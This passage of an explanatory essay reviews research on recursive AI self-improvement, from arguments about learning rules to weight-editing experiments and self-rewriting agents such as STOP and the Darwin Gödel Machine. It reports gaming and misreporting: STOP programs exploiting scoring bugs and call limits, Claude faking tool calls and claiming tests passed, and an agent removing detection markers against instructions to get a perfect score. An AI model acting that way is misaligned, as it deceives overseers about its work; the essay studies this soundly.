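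Roger Dearnaley gave a more detailed argument that November in *LLMs may find it hard to FOOM*. A language model learns to imitate the people who wrote its training text, so a huge one might imitate them very well without becoming much smarter than the smartest of them. Dearnaley allowed that extrapolation might take it to the equivalent of an IQ of 240. To go further, models at that level would have to write a new internet for their successor to learn from. He estimated that this would take 2.4 times as much text, and that each piece would take 2.4 times as much computation to produce, so the total would be 2.4², or about 5.8, times the computation needed to generate the original internet. Each further k-fold rise in intelligence would multiply the computation by k². If computing power grew only k-fold, each generation would take k times as long as the last.

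Dearnaley admitted picking that growth rate for computing power because it gave an interesting result. The more serious weakness is the assumption that a model can become generally smarter only by reading smarter authors. Readers replied that checking a mathematical proof is much easier than writing one, so a model can make many attempts and learn from those that pass. Developers now use reinforcement learning this way on problems that a program can check.

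Others thought language models lacked something basic. Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who called current models "not a path to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and said they were missing planning. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman expected progress to flatten until someone added memory and iterative exploration, perhaps by moving beyond language models.

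Much of what they found missing has since arrived, at least in part, in systems still built on language models. Harnesses provide memory and let a model try again after a failure. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says that recursive self-improvement now seems plausible because of AI's abilities in programming, mathematics, research and tool use, and its ability to work coherently for long periods. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent. According to Der Spiegel, developers still have to check that code line by line. In an earlier forum post, tomas b had argued that we would see large strides in coding and mathematics as AI approached a critical threshold, though we would also see them with ordinary rapid progress.

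Howard was speaking about the models of 2023, so later progress does not prove him wrong. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still listed robust planning among the weaknesses of current models, along with continual learning and very long tasks. A new paradigm may still be needed. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a system built on one would very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, so it would have much in common with today's models. A language model might also help people find the new paradigm, even if it could not find it alone.

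Dearnaley argued that however well a model learns to reason, its own learning process can't use that reasoning in any way more sophisticated than gradient descent. This is still true of the usual training methods, though his arithmetic has held up less well.

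## Whether the learning rule has to change

Dearnaley's argument about gradient descent concerns the second premise, that the existing learning rule can turn useful changes into a better model. However well a model reasons about AI, backpropagation and an optimizer determine how its successor's weights change. Every generation is trained with the same rule, so any weakness in the rule would affect all of them.

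### How a fixed rule might limit the loop

Backpropagation usually needs many examples, because each update moves the weights only a little. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, gave an untrained network images of handwritten digits one at a time, with two of each digit in a row. After 20 updates with the Adam optimizer, the network was still making many mistakes. When they tried other step sizes, or several updates on each image, it either learned much more slowly than their own method or forgot earlier digits. A pre-trained language model knows far more at the start and can often learn a task from fewer examples, but only because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

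A network with two inputs can show why this forgetting happens. Its output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at 0.5. In the old task, both inputs and the target are 1, so the network already gets it right. In the new task, x1 is 1, x2 is 0 and the target is 0. Training on the new task alone lowers w1 to 0 but leaves w2 at 0.5, because the gradient for w2 is 0 when x2 is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but its output on the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Setting w1 to 0 and w2 to 1 would solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds these weights if the training data include both examples.

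Learning also normally stops at deployment, because developers freeze the weights. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that the world keeps changing after training ends, so people may have to retrain the model. A deployed agent with frozen weights might discover something useful about AI research, but the discovery would not change its weights.

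The last objection is to the word "recursive". A loop that always trains its successors with the same learning rule leaves part of its improvement process unchanged, so it is not fully recursive by a strict standard such as the "open-ended" self-improvement of Chen and colleagues.

### What can change while the rule stays fixed

The usual reply is that the rule is very general. In its plainest form, one update is

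w ← w − η∇L(w; D)

where w stands for the weights, D for the data, L for the loss, η for the step size and ∇L for the list of slopes. The rule does not determine which data to use or what the loss measures, and it works with many different architectures. A model that finds better data, a better reward signal or a better arrangement of layers can feed all of them through the same rule. The family-tree network of 1986 and a modern language model both learn from slopes that backpropagation computes, and most of the difference between them lies in everything else.

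Better choices of data can also get around some of the learning rule's weaknesses. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with new, or avoid it by training a successor from scratch on all the material together. A model with frozen weights can't learn, but the self-improvement loop can continue because each successor has its own training run.

Freezing the weights is also partly a choice. Chen and colleagues use the term test-time training for methods that update the weights during deployment, in response to the current query or session. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of such learning is "loss of certification", more than computing time. The benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests for a released model all refer to one exact set of weights. If those weights change, the results no longer describe the model in use. The paper proposes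 a way for a model to update its weights repeatedly while the released file stays the same, and proves that training cannot leave the permitted set of weights.

The need for many examples is harder to get around. It matters little where a computer can easily produce and check practice problems. But if each example takes a month-long experiment, a learning rule that needs thousands of them is a serious handicap.

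The objection about recursion seems weaker. When a language model proposes the changes, its weights are a large part of the improver, and they change from round to round. Yudkowsky's example of weak self-improvement is human culture, which leaves the brain unchanged. This loop changes the model's equivalent of the brain, even if the training method stays the same. A fixed learning rule is therefore compatible with strong self-improvement. It is more likely to affect how fast the loop goes and where it levels off than whether it can start.

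A model can even learn to make better use of a fixed learning rule. In SEAL, a system that Zhou and colleagues describe, a language model writes its own training material or update instructions, and ordinary fine-tuning applies them. The model is then rewarded according to how well the updated version performs, so it learns to write better material. However, SEAL does not complete the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Self-Editing* points out that it discards the updated weights after each episode. MetaRSI similarly returns to the base model for each new round of training.

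### Weights that nobody can read

A different objection is that a model may be unable to improve weights it can't interpret. According to *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025), weights have traditionally been viewed as "opaque byproducts of optimization" that are hard to interpret or manipulate.

A model that cannot read its own weights can still train a successor, as people have done for many generations of models without reading the weights. The objection therefore rules out the direct redesign that Yudkowsky imagined, but not the slower route through training.

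Recent experiments suggest that a model can also edit its own weights to some extent. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, the model received its graded answers to practice problems and could write Python code to inspect and change its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In one session it found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens before finishing, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction in which they differed, and slightly weakened that direction in one early layer.

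The edit behind the 6.6-point gain on unseen problems was simpler. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a particular type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. On one of the problems, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered. Much of the gain seems to have come from letting the model finish work it could already do.

Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use rose over eight such sessions and never fell. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted one in the other three. But every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. The sessions were a search for a good edit, and they do not show whether an edited model is better at editing.

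Another part of the experiment tested whether the model could find a fault. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, after which the copy solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It first guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers, and its first repairs failed. It then compared the largest weight in each of a set of matrices with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and no more than 163 in the others. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised accuracy to 55%, so the other 19 changes lowered it. The repair also worked on image problems, although the model had tested it only on text. Finding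 such a large outlier is useful, but it is much easier than working out how ordinary weights produce an ability.

*Recursive Self-Editing* comes closer to a recursive loop, because the edited model writes the next edit. In each generation, a model with 27 billion weights answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each and reviews its answers. In each of eight separate sessions, it then writes a program that makes a small change to its weights. The loop tests the eight edited models on a separate set of 500 held-out problems and keeps the best one if it beats the current model.

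| Generation | Score on the selection problems | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | |
| 1 | 75.15% | +1.20 |
| 2 | 75.65% | +0.50 |
| 3 | 75.75% | +0.10 |
| 4 | 76.45% | +0.70 |
| 5 | 76.45% | no edit accepted |

The third edit was selected because it produced two more correct answers out of 2,000 (four answers to each of 500 problems). Picking the best of eight candidates will often produce a difference that small by luck. On a separate set of 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000, which is a little over half the gain on the selection problems.

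It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from a better editor. People built the editing tools, and the prompt suggested a typical way to construct an edit. Each generation could also read the programs and results of earlier ones, so later generations might have done better only because they had more of this material. The researchers could test this by giving the original model the same material and asking it to write the next edit.

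*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that carries out tasks in an environment and edits its own weights between working periods. One small change to a single layer altered how its replies began and reduced its runs of wasted steps. Of four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion weights found an edit that lasted, which matches what Fan and colleagues saw. Direct editing may become more useful as models improve, but so far it has made modest corrections to models that backpropagation had already trained.

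### Networks that learn in other ways

Researchers have also tried to replace parts of the learning rule. The smallest change is to use a learned optimizer. Backpropagation still computes the slopes, but a second network takes the loss and the slopes as input and decides how far to move each weight. Researchers train this second network by having it train other networks and adjusting it based on how well those networks perform. Kirsch and Schmidhuber cite a 2020 paper in which Metz and colleagues used learned optimizers "to train themselves".

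Kirsch and Schmidhuber went further and put the whole learning algorithm inside a network. They replaced each weight, which is ordinarily a single number changed by a separate program, with a tiny network that has its own memory. These tiny networks pass messages forward from the input and backward from the error at the output, and each one updates its memory as messages arrive. The system therefore learns whenever it runs, without a separate step to compute gradients.

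All the tiny networks follow the same instructions, stored in about 2,400 shared parameters, but each has its own memory. Together, the memories store what the system has learned in about 257,200 changing numbers. Because the instructions are so small compared with the memory, they have little room to store the answers to a particular task and have to describe a more general way of learning.

In their first experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber used gradient descent to train the instructions to imitate backpropagation. The system then learned to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy with one layer and 87% with two. It also learned to recognise items of clothing, which were new to it, with 80% and 76% accuracy respectively. Ordinary gradient descent still did better, perhaps because small errors in the imitation added up.

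In the second experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber searched for a learning rule using evolution strategies instead of supplying one to copy. This method tries random variations of the parameters and moves towards the ones that work well. The rule it found learned considerably faster than gradient descent when images arrived one at a time, and it also worked on the clothing images. In the test with two of each digit, it nearly always got the second one right after a mistake on the first. It seemed to learn by quickly associating an image with its label, in a way they call "qualitatively different from gradient descent".

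These were small problems, though, and the system did not quite match ordinary training on large batches of data. It also needs a lot of computation, because the computation for each weight grows with the square of the size of its memory. In the second experiment that memory held 16 numbers, which gives a factor of 256. Kirsch and Schmidhuber called the work a proof of concept.

### A matrix that rewrites itself

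The self-referential weight matrix of Irie and colleagues has no separate set of instructions. A single matrix of weights, W, processes the input and also produces the changes to itself. For each input it gives four things: the layer's normal output, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. The key selects which part of the matrix to change, and the query retrieves the new content for it. Leaving out some functions that keep the numbers in range, the update is

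W ← W + β(Wq − Wk) ⊗ k

Here Wk is what the matrix currently returns for the key, and Wq is what it should return. The symbol ⊗ combines two lists of numbers into a table the size of W. Suppose the key picks out a single column, and one entry in that column is 0.2 but should be 0.6. A learning rate of 0.5 moves the entry halfway, to 0.4.

The rows that produce the key, the query and the learning rate are part of W, so a change to W can alter how W makes its next change. This is a small version of a system that rewrites its own learning rule. Gradient descent finds the starting values of W, which are very important because they encode the first method of self-modification.

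Irie and colleagues compared their self-referential matrix with a similar network in which a separate, fixed set of weights writes the changes. Both had to sort photographs into five classes after seeing a few labelled examples. With one example per class, both scored 47.0%. With five, the self-referential matrix scored 61.4% and the other network 62.7%. In a harder test, the networks first learned to sort handwritten characters and then had to switch to photographs without warning. The self-referential matrix scored 53.3% on the photographs and the other network 50.4%. Being able to modify how it changes itself may have helped the matrix adapt, but the advantage was small.

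### Learning within the prompt

Language models already have a second way of learning. If a prompt contains a few worked examples in an invented notation, a good model can often solve the next one, although none of its weights have changed. The examples affect the intermediate values the network computes, which affect how it handles the rest of the text. Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe the same arrangement in earlier networks with memory, where the trained weights hold a learning algorithm and the network's temporary activity holds what the algorithm has learned. Irie and colleagues note that some simplified versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are mathematically equivalent to networks that rewrite a temporary set of weights as they read.

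This kind of learning can replace a conventional training algorithm on some tasks. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026), a language model proposes a policy (a rule for choosing actions), then proposes another in the next round to raise the total reward, without any gradient steps. The method was competitive with standard reinforcement learning in many environments. It did worse at controlling simulated bodies that need finely graded movements, where the model apparently had trouble designing a good policy.

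Dearnaley said that a model's learning process can't make use of its reasoning, but learning within the prompt is an exception. A model can read a result, work out why an attempt failed and try something else without waiting for gradient descent. What it learned disappears with the prompt, though, so it reaches the next round only if the harness saves it in a file or a later training run puts it into the weights.

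Most of these alternatives depend on backpropagation. It trains the language models that learn from prompts, and gradient descent found the starting values of the self-referential matrix and taught Kirsch and Schmidhuber's system to imitate backpropagation. The main exception is the rule that Kirsch and Schmidhuber found with evolution strategies. This dependence is a weak argument against bootstrapping, because a seed only has to begin with backpropagation, and these experiments show that backpropagation can produce systems that learn in other ways. A later system might use one of those ways to train its successors. But no one has yet shown that any of the alternatives can pre-train a large language model from scratch, so for now a loop would have to keep returning to backpropagation.

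### Learning algorithms found by machine

A loop could also search directly for a better learning algorithm. Such searches have had some success on a small scale. Kirsch and Schmidhuber mention a program search by Real and colleagues (2020) that rediscovered backpropagation. More recent searches have mostly kept backpropagation and looked for a better loss or a better way to combine models.

Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning, where people have traditionally written the loss as a set of equations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions, which estimate future reward. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that DiscoRL, a machine-discovered method, matched or beat the best existing methods on several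 benchmarks.

In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces the equations. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent minimises. At first the meta-network is random, so agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents train with it, each in its own environment. The program uses their performance to calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their learning, then changes it in the direction that helps. After many repetitions, the meta-network is a good learning algorithm that can train new agents.

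Agents in this system also make some predictions that the researchers give no predefined meaning. The search determines what these predictions should represent, and some came to anticipate events such as large rewards. This is fairly good evidence that a machine can find concepts for learning that nobody specified.

The researchers first ran the search on 57 Atari games, and the resulting rule also worked in two other collections of games. Adding those collections to the search produced a stronger rule, which they tested in further games such as NetHack and Sokoban. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights than those in the search. But people chose the environments, no language model took part, and the better agents did not run the next search. Gradient descent still trained the agents and improved the meta-network.

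Language models can search for learning algorithms by writing code, as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does for algorithms more generally. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that uses this approach to search for better reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. It started from GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts. POISE keeps an archive of proposals with their code, test results and written reflections, and uses it to choose what to try next. The best of 64 candidates raised a weighted average score in mathematics from 47.8 to 52.5.

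On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the number solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from eight (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). With so few problems and 64 candidates to choose from, some of this difference may be luck. The kind of improvement still matters for the second premise, because the new algorithms changed how the loss is computed from the attempts' scores and needed no change to backpropagation.

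Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, also trained the model that writes the algorithms. Their system, Self-Developing, starts by copying a seed model with about 7 billion weights. The copy, which they call the algorithm factory, writes short programs that merge the seed with three related models that people had already fine-tuned on mathematics, code and science. A program can subtract the seed's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, combine the three differences, and add the result to the seed.

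In each round the factory writes 3,000 programs, of which typically 100 to 300 run. The system applies those that run to the seed and tests the merged models. It then trains the factory to write programs more like the top 3% and less like the bottom 10%. The results after three rounds on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, were as follows.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
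| Seed | 70.1% | 0.5% |
| Best from round 1 | 75.8% | 7.0% |
| Best from round 2 | 76.0% | 7.5% |
| Best from round 3 | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Best result of a human-designed method | 71.9% | 8.5% |

The discovered programs beat the human-designed methods on GSM8K and tied with them on MATH. They also worked with three models not used in the search, reaching 78.8% on GSM8K. The best human-designed method the researchers tried reached 71.4%, even after they had tuned it for those models.

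Every factory works on the same original seed and writes the same number of programs, so the rounds come close to a swap test. On GSM8K, the first factory, before any training, produced 5.7 of the 6 points. The third added 0.3 points, or about four problems out of 1,220. On MATH, the third factory's advantage over the first was larger, at 1.5 points. The share of good programs also rose from round to round, but the researchers had made the sampling less random each time, which could account for some of the rise. The merged models were never used as factories, so their better mathematics could not help with the next round.

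## Rewriting the program around a fixed model

A model's harness is easier to change than its weights. An agent that can program can rewrite its own harness, and the rewritten agent can then make the next change. This is the most literal form of self-modification. It also lets researchers use fairly little compute to test the fourth premise, that a better system is also better at making improvements.

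### Proof before change

The idea first took a precise form in theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility function, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

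The proof searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof of one particular statement:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of keeping the current one

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. If its axioms are correct, the machine therefore never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

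Some of these proofs would be easy. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of one subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must reject some helpful changes because it can't prove that they help.

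Time is a more practical limit. The initial search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-finding program would need, but that constant can be as large as 10²⁰ for a program of 20 instructions, each drawn from a set of ten.

Learned systems make it harder to prove that a change will help. Schmidhuber's machine can treat readings of its own memory as theorems, so it could record that an agent with a new tool solved 60 of 100 tasks. To prove that the tool will help in future, it would also need axioms about what the future tasks will be like and how a network with billions of weights will respond to them. Nobody knows how to derive those responses except by running the network. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a testing tool that suits one setting but may confuse the agent in another. They consider proofs of future benefit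 impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

### STOP and the move to testing

The alternative is to try a change and measure the result. This gives up the guarantee, since a change that passes its test may still make later changes worse. This approach also needs something that can propose sensible changes to code, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible version of the Gödel machine could not be built until powerful language-model agents arrived.

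An early example is STOP, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) describe in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Its central part is an improver, a program that takes a utility function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

People wrote the first version, called the seed improver. It simply prompts the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest utility.

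Since an improver is also code, it can take the place of s. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the average utility of the solutions it produces on some practice tasks. In each round, the current improver prompts the model for better versions of its own code, scores each one and returns the best, which then runs the next round.

The practice task was a puzzle with strings of ten bits, each labeled by whether a hidden subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds. The most common strategy GPT-4 produced was to keep a list of the best attempts so far and develop several of them.

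Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, with the seed on five tasks that had not been used to develop the improver. Both started from the same solutions, so this was a swap test.

| Task | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing grids of strings | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
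| Cutting a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Performance fell with weaker models. With GPT-3.5, it fell on average, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Some of its improvers changed random strings in the code. Short solutions often still worked after these changes, but the improver's own, longer code did not. Performance fell more slowly with the open model Mixtral, because most of its changes were small and harmless.

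The loop also produced programs that scored well because of mistakes in the scoring. One early utility function divided the number of correct predictions by the number of tests, but some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the reported accuracy exceeded 1,000%. This can happen if the software compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 of each and half the pairs matching, the reported accuracy would be 5,000%. Other programs exceeded the limits on calls to the model. When nothing enforced those limits, these programs scored higher, so the loop selected them.

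### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP rewrites one short program and keeps only the latest version. Later systems, such as Gödel Agent, rewrite a whole agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Gödel Agent the first self-referential agent framework based on a language model. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent rewrites itself by monkey patching, which means changing a program's code in memory while it runs.

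If a system keeps only its latest version, one bad edit can spoil everything that follows. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping an archive of agents. It began with one deliberately simple agent, which used the frozen model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The main test was SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source software projects. The agent has to edit the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see.

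Each of the 80 rounds had four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent's failed attempt at a task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the best agents go on to 140 more. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

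The choice of parent is random, but favours agents that score well and have few children. An agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved only 40% but has no children gets about 0.27, so it is more likely to become a parent. The line that led to the best agent included two that scored below their own parents.

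The best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. It could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. It also tried again if its first answer was empty or changed only test files. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. It rose less on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had favoured agents that scored well on those 50 tasks by chance.

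Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the loop with one part changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the control with a frozen improver. Its agents could still build on one another's code, but the agent making the edits never got better, and the gains soon tapered off. The share of children that could still edit code was also lower in the control (32.5%) than in the full loop (51.3%). Both results support the fourth premise.

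However, the comparison was unequal, because the full run cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks, while the control cost about $10,000. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend comparing such loops with a non-recursive search that uses the same resources. Such a search might have closed some of the gap. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full loop only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

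The agents could also have gamed the benchmark, because o1 saw the hidden tests when it proposed changes. The researchers read the agents' code and found no memorised answers. However, an agent did game its score in a separate experiment, which measured how well agents prevented Claude from inventing tool calls. Claude sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as plain text, and could report that every test had passed without running any. The researchers detected this with special markers in the log of real tool calls. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real fixes. Another, after only two modifications, got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code.

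### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at editing itself, since self-editing is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that guide such loops with how well an agent's descendants eventually did. The correlations were only 0.27 to 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA.

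Their own system estimates an agent's promise from the share of attempted tasks that its clade passed, where the clade is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants passed 8 of 40, while agent B passed 9 of 20 and its descendants passed 25 of 40. A scored higher than B on its own tasks, 60% against 45%. But A's clade passed 20 of 60, or 33%, and B's passed 34 of 60, or 57%, so the system is more likely to expand B. It chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results still get chosen sometimes.

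This estimate correlated better with later success, at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The best agent reached 56.7% in the SWE-bench experiment, compared with 50% and 53.3% for the two rival methods, and the search used less computing time. Wang and colleagues also prove that a perfect version of the estimate would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes, among other simplifications, that only the final agent matters and that tests are repeatable. A perfect version would also require knowing how the search will turn out.

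A clade may be productive because its code was easy to improve rather than because it had a good improver. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives better evidence because it separates these two explanations. It puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program, and lets the system edit both. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that turned failures into proposals was fixed.

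The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, and did better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Its improver had learned to keep a memory and track performance across rounds. The researchers then moved agents from those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred agents could still produce better graders, and nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than the task agent. An improver can therefore get better while the model inside it stays the same. In Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test, by contrast, the discovered agent was no better as an improver than the one people had built. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that their system's improvement accelerates.

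### New ability or better use of the model?

These loops clearly raise the whole system's performance, but it is less clear whether they add ability or only draw out what the frozen model already has. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and the harness can check whether an answer is correct. With ten attempts, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even though the model hasn't improved. More attempts won't help with a problem the model never solves.

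Besides repeating attempts, a harness can split a task into steps that the model can manage, run a program to do a calculation, or save facts that the weights don't contain. So a system with a frozen model has no fixed limit on what it can do. But the model still has to generate the steps, carry them out and detect mistakes, and its skill at these does not grow.

Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain seems to have come from better use of the model. OpenHands, a human-built harness, scored 51% with the same version of Claude on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The loop started from a very bare harness and roughly caught up with human engineers. That is an achievement for an automatic process, but it doesn't show that the loop can get more out of a model than people already do.

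Zhang, Hu and colleagues also put other models into the first and best harnesses from each search.

| Benchmark | Model | First harness | Best harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
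| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The SWE-bench harness helped all three models, so its benefits were not specific to one of them. The newer Claude scored slightly below the older one with the first harness and 9.5 points above it with the best one, which suggests that the first harness had limited both. The Polyglot results are less encouraging because the search improved o3-mini a good deal, but the resulting harness added little to either Claude model. Both Claude models scored higher with the first harness than o3-mini did with the best one, so switching to a better model raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of rewriting did.

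Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent. Wang and colleagues report stronger transfer for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Their system developed an agent with GPT-5-mini, which they then ran with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks. It matched the best officially checked human-built agents.

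### What saved knowledge can add

Recursa, a system from Alibaba, changes only its instructions, skills and memory, while its control code and model stay fixed. In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the system on the files of an imaginary law firm, which contain about 108 million tokens. The model first explores the files and writes notes on how to navigate them. It then attempts training tasks, works out why it failed, edits its notes and tries again. It keeps only edits that fix failures without breaking tasks it had already passed. Several copies work on different topics in parallel, and another merges their notes.

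On 100 held-out tasks, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The average share of requirements met rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.1% with DeepSeek and from 83.2% to 84.4% with Qwen. The models were already getting most of each answer right, and the notes helped them get more answers completely right.

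Some of the information in the notes was probably already in the model. One task asked for the latest signed deal with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before learning, Qwen accepted only clauses with that heading. Afterwards it also looked for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and found a later deal. Another task depended on how this firm classified its cases. The model's weights could not have contained that information, and the loop added it from the files.

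### Where the gains level off

Recursa's best results came early. Zhu and colleagues describe five rounds of learning, but the versions they report come from the second round with DeepSeek and the first with Qwen. The DeepSeek result may slightly overstate Recursa's performance. The second-round version scored 55% on the held-out tasks, compared with 48% for the first-round version, but it scored lower on the training tasks (48.7% against 51.3%), so choosing by training score would not have picked it.

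It is harder to say where the coding loops level off. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run of the Darwin Gödel Machine would keep improving, but they expect the underlying model to limit its progress. They also note that better models now do well on coding benchmarks with simpler harnesses, so some of what these loops discover may become unnecessary. Tools, outside memory and parallel work should remain useful, because a model can't fully replace them.

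The results are moderately encouraging for the fourth premise. STOP with GPT-4 and the hyperagents both produced improvers that did better on new tasks, without any change to the model. But every new idea had to come from the same frozen model, and STOP's results with GPT-3.5 show how much depends on that model. A loop could get past this limit by improving the model as well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite its own training script, but they did not try this because training a model takes so much computation. Zhu and colleagues suggest the more modest step of training the model on the knowledge accumulated in its own notes.

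## Training a model on its own output

Training a model on its own notes would move knowledge from the harness into the weights, where it could affect everything the model does. Developers already train models on selected samples of their own output, and this can improve abilities that stay fixed when the weights are frozen. The source of the improvement is less obvious, since the model learns only from text it could already write.

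### What selection adds

In each round of self-training, the model writes several attempts at each problem, an evaluator scores them, a program keeps the good ones, and backpropagation trains the model on those. The next round starts from the updated model. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on the bad attempts.

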